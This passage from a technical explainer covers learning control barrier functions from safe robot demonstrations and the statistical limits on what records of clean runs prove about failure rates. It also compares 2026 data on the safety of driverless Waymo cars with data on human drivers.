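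The filter needs no information about the task, so the same barrier can be used with a cloned policy or a planner. If the robot starts slightly outside the safe set, but where the inequality can still hold, the filter also steers it back. The proof assumes exact dynamics and a filter that acts continuously. A real computer acts only at intervals, so the filter needs some extra margin.

Finding $h$ is the difficult part. The formula for a car and a wall comes from school physics, but most robots are more complicated. Demonstrations help because every recorded action is a candidate for the action the inequality requires.

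### Fitting a barrier to safe runs

The method of Robey and colleagues takes the dynamics, the recorded states and actions, and a geometric safety rule such as a minimum distance between vehicles. It then has three steps:

1. Put a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each recorded state. Together the balls form the covered region, which must obey the geometric rule. If a ball crosses the limit, the engineers shrink $\epsilon$ or drop the sample.
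2. Surround the covered region with a thin layer and fill it with computer-generated points at spacing $\bar\epsilon$. The method treats these points as unsafe, though many may be harmless. Nobody has to visit them or say what action to take there.
3. Find the smallest function $h$, by a suitable norm, that satisfies

$$h(x_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}, \qquad h(x_j) \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \nabla h(x_i)\cdot\big(f(x_i)+g(x_i)u_i\big) + \alpha(h(x_i)) \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} .$$

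Here $x_i$ is a recorded state, $u_i$ is the expert's action in that state, and $x_j$ is a point in the layer. The three $\gamma$ values are positive margins.

The third condition requires the expert's action to satisfy the barrier inequality. This keeps the computation simple, because the method doesn't have to search for a suitable action. But the condition can be too strict, since it rejects a function if the expert's action fails the inequality, even when another action would satisfy it.

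If every demonstration circles the same empty floor, the layer also marks points in the middle as "unsafe," even though nothing dangerous is there. Robey and colleagues allow engineers to leave those points out if the robot cannot get from the middle to real danger without crossing the certified set, where the filter would keep it safe.

### From samples to a whole region

The three conditions apply at separate points, and the robot will almost never return to exactly one of those points. The method uses Lipschitz constants to extend the conditions to the states in between. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most it can change per unit of distance, the same kind of limit that SafeOpt places on its scores.

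Take a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² when 35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The inequality required only 4, so there is something to spare. In the form with zero on the right, its left side is

$$-20 + \frac{20 \times 5}{8} + 10 = 2.5 .$$

Each metre closer to the wall lowers this by 1, so at the same speed the recorded braking is still enough at 32.5 metres, 2.5 metres closer than where it was recorded. Extra speed reduces the margin more, and a car going 1 m/s faster at 35 metres needs to brake at more than 5 m/s².

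In general, let $q$ be the left side of the inequality with the expert's action held fixed, and let $L_q$ be its Lipschitz constant. Anywhere in the ball around a sample,

$$q(x) \ge q(x_i) - L_q\,\epsilon \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} - L_q\,\epsilon ,$$

which is non-negative if $\epsilon \le \gamma_{\text{dyn}}/L_q$. The same reasoning keeps $h$ non-negative around the safe samples if $\epsilon \le \gamma_{\text{safe}}/L_h$, and negative throughout the layer if $\bar\epsilon < \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L_h$.

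These requirements conflict at the edge of the data. If a sample's ball reaches the edge of the covered region, $h$ must be at least zero there to satisfy the sample's requirement and below zero to satisfy the layer's. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the first requirement for samples close to the layer, which leaves a buffer where $h$ can pass from positive to negative. As a result, the region certain to be in the safe set is smaller than the region the data cover.

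A single isolated demonstration therefore certifies nothing. Its samples lie along a thin curve, so the ball around each one reaches the edge, and the samples all fall in the buffer. A sample can be kept only if other samples surround it on every side, which takes at least $d+1$ neighbours in $d$ dimensions, or seven in six dimensions. The earlier and later states of the same run mostly lie along one line, so they don't surround it.

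### A ring in the plane

Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions on one example, a point in the plane with two controls. The point had to keep both coordinates at or below 1. The expert's runs followed circles around the origin with radii of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33. Shorter runs headed inwards from a radius of 0.47 and outwards from 0.13. The unsafe points lay on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5.

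The recorded states had $\epsilon = 0.01666$ and the unsafe points $\bar\epsilon = 0.0333$. Dividing each margin by its spacing gives the steepest slope the theorem allows:

| Condition | Margin | Spacing | Largest Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier inequality | 0.01 | 0.01666 | about 0.6 |
| Positive on safe samples | 0.1 | 0.01666 | about 6 |
| Negative on the layer | 0.3 | 0.0333 | about 9 |

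Between the circles of radius 0.33 and 0.5, $h$ must fall from at least 0.1 to at most −0.3. This requires a slope of at least 2.4 somewhere, which is well within the limits of 6 and 9. It exceeds the limit of 0.6, but that limit applies only where the expert's action satisfies the inequality with no more than the required margin. Robey and colleagues tested each sample using its actual margin, so a sample with 0.05 to spare could have a slope of 3.

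Every sample passed, but the check was slightly weaker than the theorem requires. It used the slope at each sample instead of the steepest slope anywhere in the ball around it. The difference is probably small over a distance of 0.017 for a function this smooth.

The certified safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, just over half the area of the ring that the data covered. The real limit was much farther out, and the expert's controller used a barrier function that covers the whole permitted region, up to coordinates of 1. The learned barrier function shows where the demonstrations went but little about where danger begins. In simulation, runs that started well outside the ring that the data covered also moved into the certified ring, which is encouraging, though the proof doesn't apply to them.

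### What coverage costs

Covering even this small ring takes at least 700 balls of radius 0.01666. The $(r/\epsilon)^d$ rule gave a million samples in six dimensions for a ratio $r/\epsilon$ of 10, but the region covered in the planar example was 0.93 across, or 56 times $\epsilon$. With that ratio, six dimensions would require about 31 billion samples. A robot recording ten states a second would need almost a century to collect them.

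Larger margins reduce the number only if $h$ does not become proportionally steeper. If $\alpha$ is linear, doubling $h$ doubles every margin but also every Lipschitz constant, so the permitted spacing stays the same. An expert who heads straight away from danger makes $h$ rise quickly without making it steep, which explains why Robey and colleagues want demonstrations of moving away from the unsafe region. Such demonstrations are easier to give on a robot with strong brakes or motors.

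The other remedy is to describe the robot with fewer numbers. Two aircraft have six coordinates, but whether they collide depends on the position and heading of one relative to the other, which takes only three. With ten steps per dimension, the grid then has a thousand points instead of a million. A team can do this only if it knows that the discarded numbers don't affect safety.

### Two simulated aircraft

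The larger test in the 2020 paper had no such proof. Robey and colleagues trained neural networks to keep two simulated aircraft at least 0.5 units apart, using the 400 runs by a controller and, separately, the runs by human players. They turned the three conditions into penalties, so a trained network could still violate some of them. Checking the conditions after training is also hard, because no efficient method gives a tight limit on how fast a network's gradient can change.

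They then started the aircraft facing each other on a circle, where the two would have collided without a filter. Both learned barriers kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tested. The learned barriers were somewhat more conservative than the formula from earlier work, which let the aircraft pass closer to each other.

Robey and colleagues still used the minimum distance between aircraft when they trained on human demonstrations. They drew their unsafe samples from positions where the aircraft were within 1.1 times that distance, so the networks learned how to avoid a predefined danger.

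### Allowing for model and camera errors

Exact dynamics and exact knowledge of the state are strong assumptions for a real car. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, replace them with a model and limits on its errors. Their inequality is

$$\nabla h\cdot(\hat F + \hat G u) + \alpha(h) \ \ge\ \lVert\nabla h\rVert\,\big(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\lVert u\rVert\big) + C\,\Delta_X .$$

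$\hat F$ and $\hat G$ are models of $f$ and $g$, and $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_G$ are their largest possible errors. $\Delta_X$ is the largest error in the estimated state, and $C$ bounds how quickly the rest of the inequality changes with the state. If a camera can misjudge the distance to the wall by 2 metres, a car that seems to be 35 metres away at 20 m/s may be only 33 metres away, so it has to brake at 4.8 m/s² instead of 4. If it seems to be 26 metres away, no amount of braking satisfies the inequality. Each extra metre of error therefore shrinks the safe set by a metre.

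Lindemann and colleagues also create the unsafe points differently. Filling a layer around the data with points is impractical when the state has many dimensions, so they relabel the outermost recorded states as unsafe. To find these, the algorithm counts how often each state appears among the 200 nearest neighbours of the others. States at the edge appear less often because they have neighbours on only one side. In their driving experiment, this relabelled 40% of the safe data as unsafe, which is a large loss when demonstrations are hard to collect.

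They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the barrier controlled the steering and a built-in controller set the speed. The demonstrator was a controller with full knowledge of the car's state. To reduce the data needed, they described the car relative to its lane, using its sideways distance from the planned path, heading error, speed and one internal variable of the speed controller. The training data came from a left turn on one course, and the tests also used a second course that was not in the training data.

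In the first version, the barrier function received the exact state, and one run on the second course ended in a collision. The theorem guarantees that a car starting inside the safe set stays there if all the conditions hold, so in that run the car started outside the set or at least one condition failed. Lindemann and colleagues say it may not be possible to satisfy every condition in practice, and they accept functions that satisfy them well enough for the application.

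In the second version, a neural network estimated the sideways distance from dashboard camera images, and the other three quantities were still exact. Relative to the demonstrator, the car strayed further from the path than in the first version, which is unsurprising because the demonstrator did not have to rely on a camera.

The guarantee now holds only if the errors stay within their limits. Lindemann and colleagues set all three limits to 0.1 and report the camera network's accuracy on its training images. A valid limit has to hold for every image the car will encounter, including those taken in low sun or through a dirty lens. The theory also assumes that an image determines the state uniquely, but two stretches of road can look the same in fog.

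### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Castañeda and colleagues generate unsafe examples in a third way for their in-distribution barrier functions, which Yang and Sibai describe and use as a baseline. The method first clones the demonstrator with a policy that gives each action a probability. At every recorded state, it picks actions that are unlikely under the cloned policy, simulates them and labels the resulting states unsafe. The barrier then keeps the robot in states similar to its training data, which also protects any learned controller from distribution shift.

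This method needs no definition of failure, but it does not distinguish what is dangerous from what is merely unusual. When demonstrations are dense, it can also label the same state both safe and unsafe. For example, a driver at 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall rarely brakes fully. Doing so for a tenth of a second would bring the car to about 58 metres at 19.2 m/s, a state that a slightly slower driver passes through on an ordinary trip. Yang and Sibai found such overlaps in their two-dimensional tests, and expect fewer in high-dimensional spaces, where recorded states lie further apart.

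### Barriers from inferred constraints

Yang and Sibai's own method, ICL-CBF, gets its unsafe labels from inverse constraint learning. Besides the demonstrations, it needs the dynamics and the reference controller that ignores safety. It runs in a loop:

1. Simulate the reference controller from random starting points. Many of these runs fail, which harms nobody in simulation.
2. Label each simulated state as safe or unsafe, according to whether the current constraint function is below a threshold $\delta$.
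3. Train a neural barrier on the labels, with penalties much like those in the aircraft test.
4. Filter the reference controller through the barrier and simulate it again.
5. Retrain the constraint function to tell the filtered controller's states from the expert's, as Kim and colleagues do, then start again.

Because the constraint approximates a backward reachable set, it can label a state unsafe before any failure has occurred. The other methods label a state unsafe when it lies at the edge of the data or follows an unusual action.

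Yang and Sibai tested this in four simulated environments. A point robot, which can stop instantly, has to pass a round obstacle. A pendulum must stay within limits on angle and speed. A car drives at a fixed speed past a square obstacle, and a quadrotor must not hit the ground. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, then the percentage that reached the goal. The last column gives results for the same kind of barrier trained with the true safety labels.

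| Environment | Lindemann and colleagues' method | ICL-CBF | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The in-distribution method failed in 2.8% of runs on the pendulum and 65.7% on the quadrotor.

ICL-CBF was clearly the best of the methods that had to work out their own labels. Yang and Sibai call its results comparable to those with true labels, which is fair for the pendulum and roughly fair for the point robot, but not for the quadrotor, which crashed eleven times as often as with true labels. The barrier was trained the same way in both cases, so most of those crashes must come from wrong labels.

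To save training time, Yang and Sibai replaced the barrier with a search over a grid of possible actions in all but the last round, which made the quadrotor's result worse. Without this shortcut, crashes fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer.

The older method's failures probably reflect poor coverage of the state space. The quadrotor has six state variables, so a grid with ten steps per variable has a million points, but the 60 demonstrations, of at most 300 steps each, contained at most 18,000 states. The density conditions that support Lindemann and colleagues' proof very probably did not hold, and without them the method produced a filter that was worse than having none. Yang and Sibai also ran the competing methods themselves, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

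The constraint function already separates safe states from unsafe ones, so it could be used without a barrier. Yang and Sibai tried this by searching a grid for the action closest to the reference that did not lead to a forbidden state at the next step. With a fine grid, the quadrotor crashed in 24.2% of runs, compared with 17.1% with the barrier, and each decision took about seven times as long. Both crash rates varied widely, so the difference in decision time is the more reliable result.

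ICL-CBF has no proof of correctness. The constraint is an estimate, the barrier is a neural network fitted to it, and the method doesn't check the inequality between samples. The results also depend heavily on $\delta$, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the environments. Yang and Sibai recommend trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Someone has to recognise failures during validation to count them, so in the tailgating example a team would need people to watch and judge the test runs.

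### What to expect from other drivers

The barriers so far describe what the robot itself may do, but safety on a road also depends on what others might do. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) learns limits on how reasonable drivers behave near other cars and uses them to judge whether a situation is safe.

Without such limits, an analyst has to assume that another driver may do anything their car is physically capable of, including swerving into the next lane on purpose. A reachability calculation based on that assumption classifies a vehicle as unsafe whenever another one travels alongside it, so no automated car could use a motorway.

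Leung and colleagues start from a known obstacle shape, an ellipse around the other car that extends 5.4 metres lengthwise and 2.4 metres to each side. As with distance to a wall, the brakes do not affect this function's rate of change directly, so they apply the barrier idea twice, in what is called a high-order control barrier function. For the car and the wall, the first application requires distance to fall no faster than $k$ times itself per second:

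$$v \le k\,d .$$

The second treats $kd - v$ as a new barrier, which the brakes do affect. With $k = 0.4$, a car at 20 m/s must be at least 50 metres away, and with $k = 0.2$, at least 100 metres. At 50 metres, the car must brake at $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ m/s², so $k = 0.4$ is the largest value its brakes allow at that speed.

The method learns values like $k$ from safe driving. A very large $k$ would fit any safe run, so training favours the tightest limits that still contain nearly all the data, and it gives little weight to moments when the cars were far apart. The highway model has only two such values. In a test with a fixed obstacle, Leung and colleagues tried four forms for $\alpha$. The method recovered the known behaviour with three of them but not with a purely cubic one, so here too the result depended on the engineers' choice of form.

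Leung and colleagues then use the learned limits in a game between the automated car and another driver. The other driver still picks the most dangerous action, but only from those that leave the automated car some way to satisfy the barrier inequality. The other driver moves first, so that the automated car is responsible for satisfying the inequality.

Over a two-second horizon, the worst-case analysis marked 10.92% of the grid of possible situations as unsafe. The learned version marked about an eighth of those situations as safe. It also marked as unsafe 0.15% of the grid that the worst-case analysis had marked as safe, possibly because the inequality restricts the automated car's own choices too. The unsafe region shrank mostly sideways, so cars in neighbouring lanes no longer counted as a threat. Two common simplifications, one assuming that both cars brake hard and the other that both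 keep their speed, removed slightly more of the original unsafe region than the learned version did, but they also added 2.5% and 2.8% of the grid to it.

Leung and colleagues also applied the four approaches to recorded traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. The data contained no collisions, so they expected every moment to count as safe. On their scale, where negative values mean unsafe, the lowest score was −0.37 for the learned version and −0.38 for the worst case, so learning made almost no difference in the closest encounters. Every moment counted as safe only under the hard-braking assumption, and Leung and colleagues regard this as a sign that the assumption is optimistic. The data aren't enough to tell whether it is too optimistic or the other approaches are too cautious, since some of those drivers may have been lucky.

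The demonstrations in this method describe the other road users, so if the drivers in the data were unusually considerate, the automated car will tend to expect consideration from everyone and leave less room. In other methods, a robot that learns from timid drivers becomes timid itself. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their assurances no longer hold when another driver breaks the learned limits. They have analysed only pairs of vehicles and have not yet used the results to control a car.

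## What a record of safe runs proves about the failure rate

Some of the drivers recorded on US 101 may have avoided failure by luck. A record with no failures puts an upper limit on how high the failure rate could plausibly be, and that limit falls as the record grows. It is still high with the few dozen runs that many demonstration methods use.

### The bound for clean runs

Suppose a robot fails in any one run with probability $p$, and no run affects another. The chance that $n$ runs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 10%, only about one series of 50 runs in 200 would be clean, so after 50 clean runs we can reasonably rule out 10%. By the usual convention, we rule out every $p$ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

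$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If some runs fail, the same reasoning uses the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. For one failure, the equation becomes

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 .$$

The table gives the highest failure probability that each record leaves open at 95% confidence.

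| Runs | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The surgical robot that tied a knot in all 20 of its trials could therefore still fail in almost one attempt out of seven. A team that wants to claim a failure rate below 1% needs 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if it plans to allow for one failure.

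The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a particular robot is safe. If a laboratory tests 1,000 policies that each fail in 6% of runs, about 45 of them will complete 50 runs without a failure.

### Which runs count

Fifty safe demonstrations give an upper bound on the demonstrator's failure rate, but not on that of the learned policy, whose errors can take it into states the demonstrator never visited. For the 10,000 safe demonstrations in Zhou and Li's grid example, the formula gives a bound of 0.03%, yet the policy trained on them failed in most runs.

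The 0.03% figure was wrong for the expert too, because the set contained only the good runs. The same problem would affect an estimate for the team that recorded 67 runs in a kitchen and rejected 17, if it used only the accepted runs. If three of the rejected runs endangered someone, the full record is three failures in 67 runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 11.2%. Counting only the 50 accepted runs would lower that limit to 5.8%.

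Selection can also happen without anyone deleting a file. A robot that fails in 5% of runs takes about 240 runs on average to produce 50 clean runs in a row, so a team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually get a clean record if it keeps testing. Choosing among policies has the same effect. If ten policies each fail in 5% of runs, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them completes 50 runs without a failure. To allow for having picked the best of ten, the team can divide the 5% in the formula by ten, which raises the bound for 50 clean runs from 5.8% to 10.1%. Retraining a policy after a failure is a good reason to restart the count, but the clean runs from before the retraining then don't count either.

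Counting frames instead of runs gives about the same bound on the failure rate per run. Fifty two-minute runs at ten frames per second contain 60,000 frames, so the bound per frame is $3/60{,}000$, or 0.005%. Over the 1,200 frames of a run, that adds up to 5.8% again, even if frames are assumed to be independent. In practice they are not independent, since a robot that is about to drop a plate in one frame is usually still about to drop it in the next.

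Whole runs can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose a robot's camera fails when the sun is low, and the team records ten runs on each of five days. If the weather determines whether a day's runs succeed, the team has five independent observations, not 50, and the bound is 45%.

The tests also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a vehicle completes 300 clean runs on dry roads, but one trip in ten will be in the rain. The dry runs put an upper bound of 1% on the dry failure rate but no bound on the wet one, so the vehicle could fail in up to 10.9% of all trips. A team can avoid this by drawing its test conditions at random from those in which the robot will work, but it has to know what those are.

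### What conformal prediction adds

The bound above depends only on whether each run failed. Many runs also produce a measurement, such as the error in the robot's forecast. Conformal prediction uses a set of these measurements to calculate a margin for the next run.

Suppose a car predicts its stopping distance each time it brakes. In 99 calibration runs, engineers record how far each stop exceeded the prediction, and the worst overshoot is 1.4 metres. From then on, the car adds 1.4 metres to every prediction. If the next stop happens under the same conditions, it is no more likely than any of the other 99 to be the worst of the 100. The chance that its overshoot exceeds 1.4 metres is therefore at most 1%, and engineers can conclude this without a model of the car or the road.

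In general, to allow an error level $\alpha$, engineers sort the $n$ measurements from smallest to largest and use the one with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 98 runs, the rank would be 99, but there are only 98 measurements. A 1% error level therefore needs at least 99 calibration runs, and 0.1% needs 999. With 50 runs, the lowest possible error level is about 2%.

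The 1% guarantee from 99 runs is weaker than the one that the clean-run bound gives from 299, because it is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. A team whose calibration days happened to be mild gets too small a margin and doesn't know it. With 99 runs, there is a 37% chance that the margin will be too small in more than 1% of future stops. A team that wants to be 95% sure that its own margin will be too small in at most 1% of future stops also needs 299 runs, because both requirements depend on the probability that $n$ runs all miss the worst 1% of cases.

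Using the margin may also make the original 99 stops unrepresentative, because a car that brakes earlier will approach obstacles at different speeds and distances.

Engineers can use safe demonstrations to calibrate a detector that stops a robot when a situation looks unusual. They can set the threshold so that the detector interrupts at most 1% of safe runs on average. This limits false alarms, but without examples of dangerous runs, the calibration doesn't limit how many of those the detector misses.

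### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the clean-run formula to cars, with a mile in place of a run. In 2013, American drivers covered nearly 3 trillion miles, and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, the number of miles without a death must be

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

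A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover some 275 million miles. A plan that allowed for one death would need about 435 million miles, by the equation for one failure.

Other claims about deaths need far more driving. Estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate, showing that it is lower would take about 5 billion miles, and even then the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Their formula gives roughly 11 billion miles for an 80% chance.

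Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. But no fleet drives that far without an injury. The two rates then have to be compared directly, and a large enough difference can be detected quickly.

### Driverless fleets in 2026

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, the robotaxi company that succeeded Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in *Safety Impact*, its regularly updated set of crash comparisons. The largest independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles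 from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same areas. It counts only incidents in the operators' crash reports that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

| Outcome | Analysis | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
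| Any injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Crash worth reporting to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Insurance claims support the same conclusion and don't depend on what drivers tell the police. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for bodily injury than for human drivers.

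#### Rare outcomes

Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. Waymo counts deaths in its serious-injury category without listing them separately, and it says it has not driven far enough to test deaths statistically. The human data of Teoh and colleagues show why. In those data, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one such crash in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study and six in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had none in the IIHS study, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none a third of the time. Even if Waymo had only two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, that would not clearly show it was safer than human drivers.

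The 95% reduction in serious injuries also rests on few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A fleet that averages almost nine such crashes over this distance could have had only three by chance, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%, which would still be a large improvement. Waymo counts a crash in this category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the injury, so missing reports could also make the reduction look larger than it is. Two more crashes would lower the estimate to 91%.

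#### Which human drivers to compare with

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from measuring different outcomes, since the IIHS data show a reduction of about 76% for injury crashes alone. Waymo also uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS data. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes from the whole urban area.

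Both choices are defensible, but they affect how firmly anyone can state the result. In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The 841 is the estimated difference between Waymo's injury crashes and the benchmark, and it depends on a correction for unreported crashes that has no confidence interval. Omitting the correction would be unfair to Waymo, but the difference would then be roughly 510 crashes, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

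Both benchmarks include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so neither represents a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues stress that a crash rate below the human one doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. In their study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the company's current cities get little or no snow.

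#### Empty cars

A robotaxi driving to pick up a passenger has nobody on board to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all the operators that report to the American regulator. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, which is a strong argument against empty cars explaining the whole difference.

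#### Who does the counting

Zipper (2026) takes the sceptical side of the public debate in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees, but concedes that only Waymo's researchers had done some of the important analyses, although the data were public. The IIHS study has since answered much of this objection. Teoh and colleagues built their own benchmark and judged every crash themselves, though they still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the operators for the crash descriptions.

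Those descriptions may favour the operators. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Teoh and colleagues also used the descriptions to decide which vehicle had struck the other, and their finding that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often rests on only two crashes, so it needs some caution. When Jang used the contact points instead, automated vehicles were still far less likely than human drivers to be the striking vehicle in a rear-end crash.

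#### Other fleets and older software

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so no comparable rate exists for any other company. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data and stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The 68% figure excludes these crashes, which is right for a claim about Waymo, but anyone who quotes it for driverless cars in general is leaving out bad runs.

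*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that all automated vehicles in the United States together had 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, using partly extrapolated mileage. Some of the fall may have occurred because operators no longer had to report the most trivial damage from June 2025.

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The standard applied to a laboratory robot would restart the count at zero miles for each new version. Waymo argues that splitting the record would leave too few miles to test each part, and that recent versions account for most of the distance. The pooled record is therefore good evidence about how the company develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about a version released last week.

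### Learning more from fewer trials

A robotics laboratory can't run millions of trials, so researchers look for ways to get more information from each one. One way is to stop a test as soon as the result is clear. Suppose a team needs 299 clean runs to claim a failure rate below 1%, and stops at the first failure. A policy that fails in 5% of runs will end the test after about 20 runs on average, about 279 fewer than the full test, but a policy that never fails must still complete all 299.

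Adding runs after a failure raises the chance of wrongly passing a robot. A team that planned 299 runs with no failures allowed might see one failure and add 174 runs, to reach the 473 at which one failure is acceptable. If the robot fails in 1% of runs, each plan on its own has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, but a team willing to switch to the second plan after one failure has a 7.6% chance of doing so.

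Sequential tests account for such repeated looks in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a sequential test that compares two policies when each trial either succeeds or fails. The evaluator can decide after each result whether to continue, up to a fixed maximum number of trials, without weakening the statistical guarantee. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 110 runs of each policy to tell a 2% failure rate from 10%, but only about 15 to tell 10% from 50%. A team that doesn't know how large the difference is has to plan for 110 runs of each policy with a conventional test, while a sequential test can stop early if the difference turns out to be large. The test only shows which policy is better, and that policy may still be unsafe.

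#### Adding simulated runs

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones to get a valid confidence interval for real performance. For example, one can run some scenes both in reality and in the simulator, measure the average difference, and use it to correct the simulator's average over thousands of other scenes. The real trials are then needed only to estimate the difference, which may vary less than the outcomes themselves.

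Suppose a robot fails in 20% of scenes both in reality and in the simulator, and the two disagree in 10% of scenes, half in each direction. The variance of a real outcome is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the variance of the difference between the real and simulated outcomes is 0.10, so the team needs about 37% fewer real trials for the same precision.

The saving disappears when failures are rare. If the robot fails in 1% of scenes and the simulator disagrees with reality in 1%, the variance is 0.0099 for the failures and 0.0100 for the disagreements. The simulator then doesn't help, even though it matches reality in 99% of scenes. To help, it would have to predict the robot's failures. Even if the simulator and reality agree in all of 50 real trials, the clean-run formula gives an upper bound of 5.8% on their disagreement rate.

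#### Looking for failures on purpose

Falsification saves the most trials when the system has failures to find. Suppose one trip in 100 is on a wet road, and a vehicle fails in 10% of wet trips and never in dry ones. Random testing finds a failure about once in 1,000 trips, while testing only on wet roads finds one about once in ten.

Showing that failures are rare is less efficient. Thirty clean runs on wet roads limit the wet failure rate to 9.5%, so wet roads add less than 0.1% to the overall rate. Random tests would take about 3,000 clean runs to support the same figure, but they would also cover dry roads. After the 30 wet runs, the team still needs about 3,000 runs on dry roads unless it has another reason to trust the vehicle there.

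Waymo has used the same idea to study deaths, because it hasn't yet driven enough miles to establish its fatality rate. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study tested only crashes that human drivers had had, so it doesn't measure crashes that only the software would cause.

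## What must be added to reach a safety guarantee

A team that wants to claim more than a record without failures can support must add knowledge that safe demonstrations don't contain: what counts as a failure, how the machine responds to commands, how wrong its sensors can be, and what happens when the learned policy makes a mistake.

### A written requirement and a model checker

In 2017, Zhou and Li proposed a remedy for their grid example, in which safe demonstrations produced an unsafe policy. They wrote the safety requirement as a formula and had a program check every learned policy against it:

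$$P_{\le p^*}\,[\,\text{true}\ \mathbf{U}^{\le 64}\ \text{unsafe}\,]$$

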